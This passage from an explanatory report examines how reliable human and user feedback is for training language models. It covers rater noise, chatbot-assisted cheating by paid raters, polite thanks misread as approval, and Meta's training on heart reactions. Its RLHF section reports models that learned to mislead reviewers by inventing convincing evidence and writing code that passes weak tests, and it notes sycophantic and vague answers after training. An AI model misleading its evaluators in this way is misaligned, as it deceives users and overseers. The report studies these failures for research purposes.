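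In PluriHarms, people scored prompts rather than answers, so variation in the answers can't explain the differences in scores. However, the analysis rests on seven pairs of prompts, and the team judged that the prompts in four of those pairs did differ in harmfulness. One of the four pairs compares a question about how a school records grades with one about what personal details it keeps on its pupils. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, people rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in 27% of the ratings on these four pairs, or about 106 times. The team considered those ratings correct, yet they are among the 240 "inconsistencies" behind the headline rate.

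The team judged that the other three pairs asked for the same thing in different words. On these pairs, 29% of people gave scores more than 15 points apart, and 17% more than 30 points apart. This inconsistency is a real problem, though three pairs are too few to estimate how common it is.

Two of these pairs show different kinds of error. Two questions about taking an app apart to find its weaknesses had average scores of 48.2 and 49.3, even though 22% of people scored them more than 30 points apart. Those differences cancelled out, as random errors do. For two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, one wording scored 15 points higher on average, a gap that more raters would not remove. Either the wording swayed many people in the same direction, or the raters saw a difference between the requests that the researchers didn't.

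Ghafouri and colleagues also found that removing the most inconsistent PluriHarms raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts and made the average rating more severe. They measured inconsistency by how much a rater's scores varied across prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, adjusted for how that rater used the scale. But a rater who carefully distinguishes mild prompts from severe ones will also give varied scores, so the filter may remove some good raters along with the careless ones. Whether the filter would improve a reward model remains untested.

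### Noisy labels in training and in testing

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, tested how much label noise matters in practice. They developed the models behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tried learning from users' reactions as well, but relied mainly on trained annotators who chose the more engaging of two replies. In this experiment, three annotators independently judged each pair. The team then trained reward models on three versions of the labels:

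- only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed;
- all three labels for every pair, including contradictory ones;
- one label per pair, picked at random from the three.

They tested each model on single random labels and on unanimous ones. They also tried two designs: a pointwise model, which scores each reply separately, and a pairwise model, which reads both replies and picks one. The figures are the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly:

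| Training labels | Pointwise, single-label test | Pointwise, unanimous test | Pairwise, single-label test | Pairwise, unanimous test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 59.0 | 66.8 | 59.1 | 67.1 |
| Unanimous only | 59.0 | 70.9 | 60.6 | 72.9 |
| All three labels | 58.9 | 70.6 | 61.5 | 72.1 |
| One random label | 60.2 | 71.0 | 60.7 | 72.5 |

Training appeared to barely improve the pointwise model on the single-label test, but the model gained about four points on the unanimous test. A developer with only single labels for testing might have abandoned a method that worked.

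Part of the explanation is that pairs on which annotators disagree dilute the gains. Suppose the annotators agree on half of the pairs, and training improves the model only on those. A gain of four points on unanimous pairs is then a gain of two points on the whole set. The noise also limits the best possible score. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would match every label on unanimous pairs but only two thirds of the random labels on the others, or 83% overall. Small gains are easy to miss in such a test, since even with 1,000 pairs the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. Nie and colleagues give no sample size or error margins for the experiment, so differences of a point or less between the training methods may be due to chance.

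Training on one annotator's label per pair, chosen at random, worked about as well as training on unanimous labels. We would expect this if the errors were random, because random errors weaken a preference without reversing it. Developers may therefore get more from a labelling budget by saving repeat labels for the test set. With 30,000 ratings, a developer could label 27,000 training pairs once and 1,000 test pairs three times, then test on the pairs where the annotators agree.

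Unanimous labels can be wrong. Three raters who choose at random between two answers will all agree a quarter of the time. If each rater independently has a 70% chance of choosing the right answer, 93% of their unanimous choices will be right, but if a shared misreading lowers that chance to 30%, only 7% will be. Nie and colleagues studied engagement, which is largely a matter of taste, and caution that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

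### Telling mistakes from disagreement

Developers need to know why raters disagree, because different causes need different remedies. Collecting more labels helps with occasional mistakes, but not when raters understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. These raters can disagree even if each is consistent, and the remedy is to write clearer instructions. Raters can also have different preferences. If 60% of people like short answers and 40% like long ones, neither group is mistaken, but training on the majority's choice would give everyone short answers.

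Raters tend to disagree more on unclear items. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), researchers had 165 people in the United States label texts and measured disagreement by Gini impurity, the chance that two labels drawn at random for the same text will differ. Disagreement was 14 percentage points higher for the texts on which language models agreed least than for those on which they agreed most. It was also 10 points higher for texts on which an earlier group of human coders had split than for those on which the coders had been unanimous. Developers could therefore collect several cheap AI labels for each text to find ambiguous items before they pay people.

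The language models agreed with the human coders more often than the crowdworkers did, on reliable and unreliable tasks alike. Ambiguity alone doesn't explain this gap, because the crowdworkers should have caught up on the clearer tasks if it did. These were classification tasks with written definitions, so the gap may be different when people compare chatbot answers.

For a question like the one about the lease, it helps to separate the part that has a right answer from the part that is a matter of preference. Raters can first check whether the notice period matches clause 14 and then say which reply they prefer. If they disagree about the notice period, somebody has made a mistake, but if they differ only in which reply they prefer, the developer can keep both opinions.

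Reward models can help find mistakes in the labels. Yeh and colleagues describe earlier work in which they compared the original human labels with the judgments of a committee of reward models and removed pairs with low agreement. Language models trained on the cleaned data did significantly better. This suggests that many of the removed labels were harmful, although a committee, like a single AI judge, may also reject correct labels.

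### Spam and chatbot answers from paid workers

Some bad labels come from people who aren't trying to judge the answers. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, ran a programme called Bulba Experts that was supposed to employ experts to help train Google's AI systems. According to Futurism, internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc. describe contributors flooding the programme with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". Many of the spammers were still paid. The documents show that large-scale cheating got past a major supplier's controls, but Futurism's article doesn't give the share of work that was bad.

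*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written responses from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed text written by a language model. Among those with more than five years' experience, the figure was 60%. These are shares of researchers, not of workers or responses, and some researchers probably missed such text. The paper also cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of workers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 estimate in which 34% of participants on Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions.

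Most of the 44 researchers had expected workers to use chatbots, and about three quarters of those had taken precautions. The most common precautions were warnings and attention checks, and about a third of this group disabled copying and pasting. Such measures make cheating less convenient but don't prevent it. The researchers mostly recognised chatbot text by its style or by how quickly the worker finished. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell human responses from AI-assisted ones.

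Chatbot use is even harder to detect in preference labels than in written answers, since a click on A or B has no writing style. We have no good measurement of how often raters ask a chatbot which answer is better. The effect on the data would depend on how raters cheat. A rater who clicks at random adds random error and gets half of the labels right, so if 20% of all labels are random clicks, those clicks make 10% of all labels wrong.

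A rater who copies a chatbot's verdict adds systematic error. Suppose 34% of the labels on a lease question come from a chatbot that always misses clause 14, and the remaining raters are right 60% of the time. The right answer gets only about 40% of the labels. The developer has paid human rates for AI feedback, and the human check fails on the same errors that the AI judge missed.

Even honest raters shift their labels towards a model's once they see them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators in which people who saw a language model's suggested labels often adopted them, and the overall mix of labels moved closer to the model's. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster. The model also scored much better against these labels than against labels from people who had seen no suggestions. A developer who has raters approve a model's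 labels may therefore overestimate its accuracy.

Working conditions also make labels less reliable, because even a conscientious rater will guess when she has no time to check an answer. In 2023, Fortune reported that contractors reviewing answers from Google's Bard chatbot could earn as little as $14 an hour, with minimal training and tight deadlines. A 2025 Guardian report, reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), describes a rater whose time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15. She had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words in that time, and she came to doubt the quality of her own work. These are individual accounts and don't measure how many errors the deadlines caused.

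### Known-answer questions and bonuses

Labelling companies try to catch careless work by mixing in questions to which they already know the answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, supply a simple model for working out how well such checks perform. A rater judges a share η of pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If careful raters always get the known-answer questions right, the expected score is

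expected score = (1 + η) / 2

A rater who guesses on a fifth of the response pairs will label about 90% correctly, because about half of her guesses will be right. If 100 of her 1,000 labels are for questions with known answers, she would miss about ten of them, and a fully careful rater would miss none. At $1.30 a label, those 100 questions cost $130.

Checking raters with test questions works only if the questions have clear answers, and many preference pairs don't. Easy questions show whether a rater is paying attention, but not whether she can do harder work, such as finding a specific clause in a document. Raters may also learn to recognise questions that are repeated, and they can use a chatbot to answer the easy ones.

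The usual alternative is to have an expert label some of the same pairs and count how often the rater agrees. Let p be the chance that a careful rater prefers the first answer in a pair, and q the chance that the expert does. Liu and colleagues show that

expected agreement = (1 + cη) / 2, where c is the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½)

On clear pairs, where p and q are both 0.95, a careful rater agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time, and a rater who guesses on a fifth of pairs agrees 82.4% of the time. Fewer than 100 checks would usually reveal this difference. On close pairs, where p and q are both 0.6, the agreement rates are 52.0% and 51.6%, and it would take about 60,000 checks to tell the two raters apart at two standard errors.

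Liu and colleagues calculated that, on three real datasets with many close pairs, even an inspector who knew the true preference probabilities would need at least 100 to 500 checks per rater to tell careful raters from less careful ones. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week for $1,300, and an expert charges $10 per check, 300 checks cost $3,000, more than twice as much as the labels. Liu and colleagues point out that a company with that budget could have the experts do the labelling, but it would then have to check the experts' labels.

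They propose showing raters some pairs twice instead, which tests a rater's consistency without requiring her to share the expert's taste. If careful raters change their choice on 5% of repeated pairs, a rater who guesses on a fifth of pairs and is careful on the rest will change hers on 14%. The method assumes that careful raters choose consistently, which is less certain for close pairs, as the contradictory scores in PRISM suggest. Raters can also pass by using a consistent shortcut, such as always picking the longer answer or copying a chatbot that gives the same verdict each time.

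A company can link pay to these checks, for instance by paying a fixed bonus to raters who score above a threshold or by making pay rise steadily with the score. Liu and colleagues compared both schemes with an ideal in which the company could see exactly how careful each rater was. With n checks, the loss relative to that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n under steadily rising pay, but only 1/√(n log n) under a fixed bonus. Quadrupling the number of checks therefore cuts the loss to about a quarter under rising pay and to a little under half under a bonus. No contract shrinks the loss at a faster rate than steadily rising pay.

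These results are based on the assumption that careless raters guess at random, so they don't apply to raters who use a chatbot. Paying raters more for agreeing with the majority gives them a reason to predict what others will choose and withhold justified objections. Better pay can motivate a rater to open the lease, but it doesn't help one who reads it carefully and still believes a persuasive wrong answer.

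## Raters who cannot tell that an answer is wrong

Suppose the tenant hasn't noticed clause 14, so she accepts the chatbot's answer of one month's notice and sincerely thanks it. A developer who interprets her message correctly will still record a wrong answer as a good one.

### Learning each night from the day's users

*Learning through Discernment*, published in November 2026 by Sirisilp Kongsilp of Kasetsart University in Thailand, tests what such approval does to a model over time. Kongsilp had small language models work for simulated users by day and retrained them each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. Most of the 127 runs used Qwen3-0.6B, a model small enough for a phone, in a simulated online shop called WebShop. A typical day had five steps:

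1. The model attempted 30 shopping requests, with up to 15 steps to search, browse and buy.
2. A simulated user reacted to each result.
3. A judge decided which attempts would become lessons.
4. Overnight, training adjusted a small set of added weights so that the model would imitate the accepted attempts and some recent earlier ones.
5. The next morning, the model took an exam on 50 requests it never trained on. The score, from 0 to 100, measured how well its purchases matched the requests.

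The experiments compared several judges. One used WebShop's own score, which is the true outcome, and another used the simulated user's stated verdict, read without error. In other runs, the model judged its own attempts, with or without the user's words. The last kind of judge was a separate small model that read the request and the user's reaction but never saw the attempt. Kongsilp built three versions of this small model, which we call basic, lenient and strict.

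| Judge | Simulated user | Average exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Plain or realistic | 62–63 |
| User's stated verdict | Plain | 42 |
| Basic reader | Plain | 40 |
| Model's own judgment | Plain | 27 |
| Model's own judgment plus the user's words | Plain | 23 |
| No training | Plain | 14 |
| Lenient reader | Realistic | 23 |
| Strict reader | Realistic | 45 |

Models that judged themselves improved for several days and then lost most of the gain. In five year-long runs where the model judged itself and also saw the user's words, the final score averaged 5. A single year-long run that used the true outcome instead ended at 61.

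The plain user praised only fully correct purchases. The realistic user also complained politely, changed the subject or gave up with thanks, and the lenient reader mistook some of these reactions for approval. Three of the lenient reader's five runs fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. In one case, a shopper asked for loafers under $60 and the model bought nothing. The shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left. The lenient reader gave this reaction the top score with 92% confidence, so the failed attempt became a training example.

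One bad lesson could do so much damage because few good ones offset it. Runs with a reader had at most six lessons on the first night. Seven of the 20 runs learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended at 0–3.

The skill was also simple. Before training, the model completed a purchase on 19% of exam requests. After two weeks of training on the true outcome, it did so on 99%, but the items it bought matched the requests no better than before. It had mostly learned to press the "Buy Now" button, which it stopped doing in the collapsed runs. A larger model might lose a subtler skill, such as reading a lease, more slowly.

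The shopper knew that she had no loafers, but the lenient reader misread her politeness. The strict reader first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and ignores it if not. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the lenient reader. But it recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, compared with 70% for the lenient reader.

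Four of the strict reader's five runs reached 53–60 by day 14, close to the runs with the true outcome. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night. The other four fell to 9–22 by day 60, even though no more than 10% of their lessons were failures. They received about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the true-outcome runs, but Kongsilp doesn't know whether this caused the decline. The early success is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the strict reader was created in response to the lenient reader's failure and its labelling guide contained an example almost identical to the loafers reply.

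Among the 97 runs that learned something in their first 14 days on WebShop, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The Spearman rank correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, was −0.81, or −0.61 without the true-outcome runs. Part of this correlation arises because a collapsed model can produce only failures to learn from. The first-night comparison is better evidence that bad lessons cause the damage, since all the runs started at about the same level.

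### When the user cannot see the result

Kongsilp then gave the strict reader a task on which users were often mistaken. In τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the model changes bookings, orders and phone plans in a database. The customer, played by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, sees only the conversation. One customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights, and the model failed to complete the task. The customer ended by thanking the model and saying, "That is all I needed." The strict reader scored this reaction 100 with 99% confidence, which correctly reflected the customer's satisfaction even though the task had failed.

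Of the conversations that the strict reader accepted as lessons, 80% were failures. To see how the share can be so high, let s be the share of tasks done correctly, r the chance of approval after a success, and w the chance of approval after a failure. Then

share of failures among approved attempts = (1 − s)w / [sr + (1 − s)w]

In conversations recorded before training, the strict reader found approval after 50% of successful retail tasks and 6% of failed ones. That difference is useful, but the larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed only 11% of retail tasks at the start of its runs, so about half of the approved attempts would be failures. On airline tasks, the reader found approval after 6% of successes and 30% of failures, perhaps because the right response to some requests was to refuse them. If the model succeeded at a quarter of those tasks, 94% of approved attempts would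 be failures.

Commercial chatbots fail much less often, so fewer of the answers their users approve would be wrong. If 98% of answers are right and users approve right and wrong answers equally often, 2% of approved answers are wrong. That is the same as the error rate among all answers, so the approvals don't help the developer find the errors.

The damage to the τ²-bench models is harder to attribute. Over 30 days, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate on the test tasks fell from 23% to 4% with the strict reader and to 13% with the true outcome. With three runs each, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The difference was clear on airline tasks, where the strict reader's runs ended at 2% and the true-outcome runs at 35%. About three quarters of the true-outcome lessons came from airline tasks, and performance on other tasks declined, so correct lessons may also harm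 a model if they cover its tasks unevenly. The smaller model did slightly better with the strict reader (15%) than with the true outcome (13%).

These experiments are therefore stronger evidence that approval can select the wrong lessons than that those lessons caused the whole decline. All the users were simulated, and a single author designed the shopper, the readers and the tests. Real customers might check their bookings before saying thank you. But even a real user's reaction can reflect only what the user knows about the result. If the user hasn't checked, a better reader can tell whether the thanks are for the effort or the result, but not whether the flights were cancelled.

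People can also fail to recognise good work when the evidence isn't in front of them. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read text from AI sessions and judged whether the system had followed instructions about how to work. By majority vote, they identified none of the 15 compliant responses, and they agreed little with one another (Fleiss's kappa was 0.13). The test was small and deliberately difficult, but it suggests that developers should check a record of a system's actions to find out what it did.

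### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Kongsilp's models mostly imitated attempts that a judge had accepted. RLHF can exploit a rater's blind spots more than this imitation does, because it reinforces whatever gets a high score. A rater scores what she believes happened, so an answer can score higher by being better or by making her believe that it is. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) uses a formal model of raters who see only part of what an AI system did to prove that training on their feedback can produce deceptive behaviour.

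Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in human reviewers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Reviewers had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, reviewers had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The 35 reading reviewers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the ten programming reviewers were students with Python experience. The team paid both groups more for correct decisions.

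The team trained the reading model with two different reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. The programming model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because reviewers in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. Reviewers then judged answers to 250 questions per task from before and after training:

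| Task and reward | Change in share of answers approved | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Reviewers checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so the reviewers weren't trying less hard. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and gave more consistent arguments for them. The programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test a reviewer wrote.

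In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll draw on the original code to dispute that ordinary RLHF would have this effect. The training program cut each story to at most 482 tokens, and according to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to pick the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Because the model could not learn to answer correctly, training could only improve its arguments.

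They then reran the version with Chatbot Arena votes, using a newer model that could read the full stories and reason before answering, and gave the reward model the full stories too. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on the model or the prompting as well as on the missing text.

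Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three setups, and they did not repeat the human study for any of them. In the programming task, the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be surprised if this explained most of the effect in that task.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes the original team's reply. The team argues that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. The team also says it withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

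The human measurements still hold despite this dispute, since real reviewers did approve more of the trained models' wrong answers. It remains unclear how often normal training produces such models. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, which made them more accurate and made their wrong answers mislead people far less often. That fits the critique's result, because in both cases the reward contained information about the truth.

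Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in production systems trained on user feedback. In a related case, users' votes favored agreeable answers in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which the company later withdrew.

### Rating an answer after its consequences

One remedy is to let raters see what an answer led to before they score it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot, but not the customer, could see each product's features, so it had the facts it needed to answer honestly, unlike the reading model in the disputed experiment.

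The team trained one version on ratings given straight after the conversation. For the other, it first simulated what would follow, such as the customer discovering that a television lacked the 8K resolution she wanted. A language model played the customers and supplied the ratings in training. The team then tested the two versions on 200 people, who rated the chatbot before and after finding out whether their purchase met the requirements:

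| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer that asked for a rating at the end of the chat would see only the first row, which slightly favours the chatbot that misled people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score rose by 48%, to more than 80%, while vague, misleading and unverified claims became more common in a shopping test.

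For many answers, waiting to see the outcome is inconvenient. A tenant may not learn that her notice was too short until the landlord demands another month's rent. Liang and colleagues avoid the wait by simulating the outcome, and argue that the simulation need not be perfect as long as the answer being rated can't influence it. They warn that a simple simulation may not be enough for long chains of consequences.

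An automatic test can also check too little. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs based on test results, but used only the two simplest of an average of 34 tests per problem. The model learned to pass simple tests like those its reviewers would write, without becoming better at programming.

### Critiques and evidence for raters

When there is no outcome to check an answer against, a second model can point out possible errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early version of this idea at OpenAI. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They also rated critiques, and the team used these ratings to train a model to write better ones. In most cases, the team knew which bug a good critique should mention.

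CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT did. Those contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. The team attributes the contractors' lower scores mainly to shorter reviews, followed by gaps in specialist knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs and more trivial problems than people did. Contractors who started from its comments and could edit or delete them found about as many problems as CriticGPT alone. They made fewer false claims than CriticGPT, but more than people working without it.

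The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which weren't about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in hand. In 24% of these reviews, the person found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Because CriticGPT had already picked out the suspicious answers, the comparison shows its value for deciding which answers people should review, but doesn't directly test how much a critique helps a reviewer. At $10 per review, finding each serious problem would cost about $42 with CriticGPT and about $167 without it, excluding the cost of running the critic.

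*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer trial at Google DeepMind that compared ways of showing people what an AI assistant had found. People recruited online checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7%. The fact-checker judged each sentence up to 50 times, and the team measured its confidence by the share of those judgments that gave the most common verdict.

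The team kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and sent the other 280 sentences to people. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Combining the two raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When raters could also see the AI's search results and selected quotations, it rose to 91.3%.

About 167 of the 1,918 labels were still wrong, roughly 125 of them on sentences that the AI had rated confidently and no person had checked.

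Showing raters more of the AI's work didn't always help. On doubtful sentences where the AI was right, seeing its reasoning and verdict raised individual raters' accuracy from 71% to 86%. Where the AI was wrong, seeing them made raters less accurate than they were without help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Search results and quotations alone raised accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. With practice, raters' unassisted accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate.

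*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found a better balance between the benefits and harms of AI advice. People used an AI assistant to check legal requirements for court rulings against parties who had not responded to a lawsuit. They followed some of the assistant's mistakes but caught most of them, and its correct advice improved their accuracy more than its errors reduced it.

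### Experts, time and what critics miss

Even experts can miss an AI judge's mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors overall, 55% of the largest and 29% of the smallest, and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They rarely changed their own ratings, even when they had recognised a problem.

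If 2% of answers are wrong, experts who catch 44% of errors and flag 10% of correct answers as wrong will flag about nine wrong answers and 98 correct ones in every 1,000.

More time should help with a task like finding clause 14. The correct answers in the reading task came from three to five people who had no time limit, while reviewers with three minutes often approved wrong ones. But Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit, so we can't tell how much a few more minutes would have helped. The 50-minute code reviews suggest that time alone is not enough when a reviewer lacks the necessary knowledge.

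Several AI critics together can catch more of the errors that people miss than one critic can. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had leading models and two commercial review tools look for them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also increase as a developer adds critics.

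All seven errors that every system missed were omissions of information the paper should have contained. The tenant could face the same problem if an answer gives the right notice period but doesn't say that the lease requires written notice. Every sentence in that answer would pass a fact-check, and neither she nor a critic would find the omission without asking what else the lease requires.

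## Meta's experiments with heart and thumbs-up reactions

Meta has tried using free user reactions to train two of its products. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the company's general chatbot, Meta AI, partly on the heart emojis that people left on its answers. Nie and colleagues, who built Meta's AI characters, tried several kinds of reaction and eventually gave them a minor role.

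### Who reacts

A Meta AI user leaves a heart by pressing and holding an answer and picking the emoji. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. Thumbs can be more common but are still rare. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. They clicked a thumb in 0.6% of exchanges and 2% of conversations, and the paper attributes these low rates to people's reluctance to interrupt their work.

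A low response rate would do little harm if the people who responded were typical. A random 0.1% of 100 million answers is 100,000 ratings, enough to measure average satisfaction to within half a percentage point. But people mostly rate an answer when it has delighted or annoyed them. Let q be the share of answers that satisfy the user, u the chance that a satisfied user rates, and d the chance that a dissatisfied user rates. Then

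share of ratings that are positive = qu / [qu + (1 − q)d]

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a commercial deployment where user ratings implied that 34% of answers were good, while a corrected estimate was 83%. A gap of this size would arise if dissatisfied users were 9.5 times as likely to rate an answer as satisfied users. The 83% figure was not measured directly but estimated with a correction method that Morandi helped to develop.

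Collecting more ratings doesn't solve this problem, because the developer has only two numbers, the counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and they depend on three unknowns, q, u and d. A good chatbot whose dissatisfied users are more likely to click than its satisfied ones can produce the same counts as a bad chatbot whose users all click equally often.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested corrections in a simulation, using public data in which GPT-4 had scored every answer. 62.5% of the answers were good by those scores. They simulated users who rated only some answers, with dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to respond. The plain average of the ratings was 26%, while the best correction gave 55% (95% interval 38% to 72%). That correction needed an assumption about how much more readily dissatisfied users respond, and similar statistical models without it were off by 22 to 33 percentage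 points. The assumption had been tuned to the simulator, so the method may do worse on real users.

Hearts are biased differently because they record only approval. They are concentrated in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI. A tenant is unlikely to leave a heart on a correct answer about clause 14, so a model trained on hearts learns mostly from conversations unlike hers.

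### Turning hearts into a reward

Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs because hearts were more closely linked to users coming back. They compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active in the second week. When the share of answers with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same difference went with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. The team adjusted for first-day usage, but people who already like chatbots may both leave hearts and come back, so the link doesn't prove that earning more hearts would keep more users.

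The team then built a training set of one million examples. Each contained an answer, the message it replied to, up to ten earlier turns of the conversation and a label for whether the answer got a heart. A random million would have contained about 1,000 hearts, so a model could have been right 99.9% of the time by always predicting "no heart". The team therefore raised the share of hearts to 10%, or 100,000 examples. Collecting 100,000 hearts at the natural rate takes about 100 million answers.

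Most users never leave a heart on anything, so the "no" label on the other 900,000 examples covers answers of every quality, not just ones that users disliked.

From these examples, the team trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to output p, the predicted chance of a heart. The paper calls this reward model P[Love]. With y = 1 for a heart and y = 0 for none, training minimises

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

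An answer without a heart adds 0.11 to the loss if the model predicted a 10% chance of a heart, and 2.30 if it predicted 90%. Raising the share of hearts makes all the predictions too high for ordinary use, but in principle it doesn't change how the answers rank.

Both answers in a preference pair respond to the same prompt, so the prompt can't explain why the rater chose one over the other. A heart is given to a single answer, with no second answer for comparison, so the user may have been reacting to the answer, the conversation as a whole or the good news she had just shared. To find out how much this matters, Han and colleagues randomly kept one answer from each helpfulness pair in Anthropic's HH data and labelled it good or bad according to whether the rater had chosen it. A reward model trained on these single answers predicted preferences only about 3% less accurately than one trained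 on full pairs.

This suggests that yes/no labels can work, but the test was easier than the real task. A rater had judged every prompt in the HH data, and good and bad labels were equally likely regardless of topic. With heart reactions, the topic and the user affect both how likely a reaction is and how likely it is to be positive.

P[Love] was good at predicting hearts. On 5,000 conversations from after the training period, its AUROC was 0.85, meaning that it would score a random answer with a heart above a random answer without one 85% of the time. Meta also averaged P[Love]'s scores on 10,000 fixed prompts for each of ten chatbot versions, then compared these averages with the changes in heart rates when it tested the versions on real users. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation. A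 developer could use P[Love] to estimate how users would react to a model before releasing it.

Meta had not trained any of those ten versions to earn hearts, however, so the comparison could not reveal reward hacking.

### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both learned from paid raters' preferences. The versions differed in the weight given to a third reward, P[Love], which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own prompts. The safety reward scored answers to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and P[Love] scored answers to ordinary users' messages. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, and training made the best-scoring one more likely, subject to a KL penalty.

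The team then randomly assigned users to the three versions in an A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each. The other measurements come from automated tests:

| Measure | No hearts in training | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
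| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Training on hearts raised the number of hearts per million answers from about 1,000 to 1,097 at the lower weight and 1,280 at the higher one. The 95% intervals for these increases are 0.7–18.7% and 18.7–37.4%. They are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can leave many hearts.

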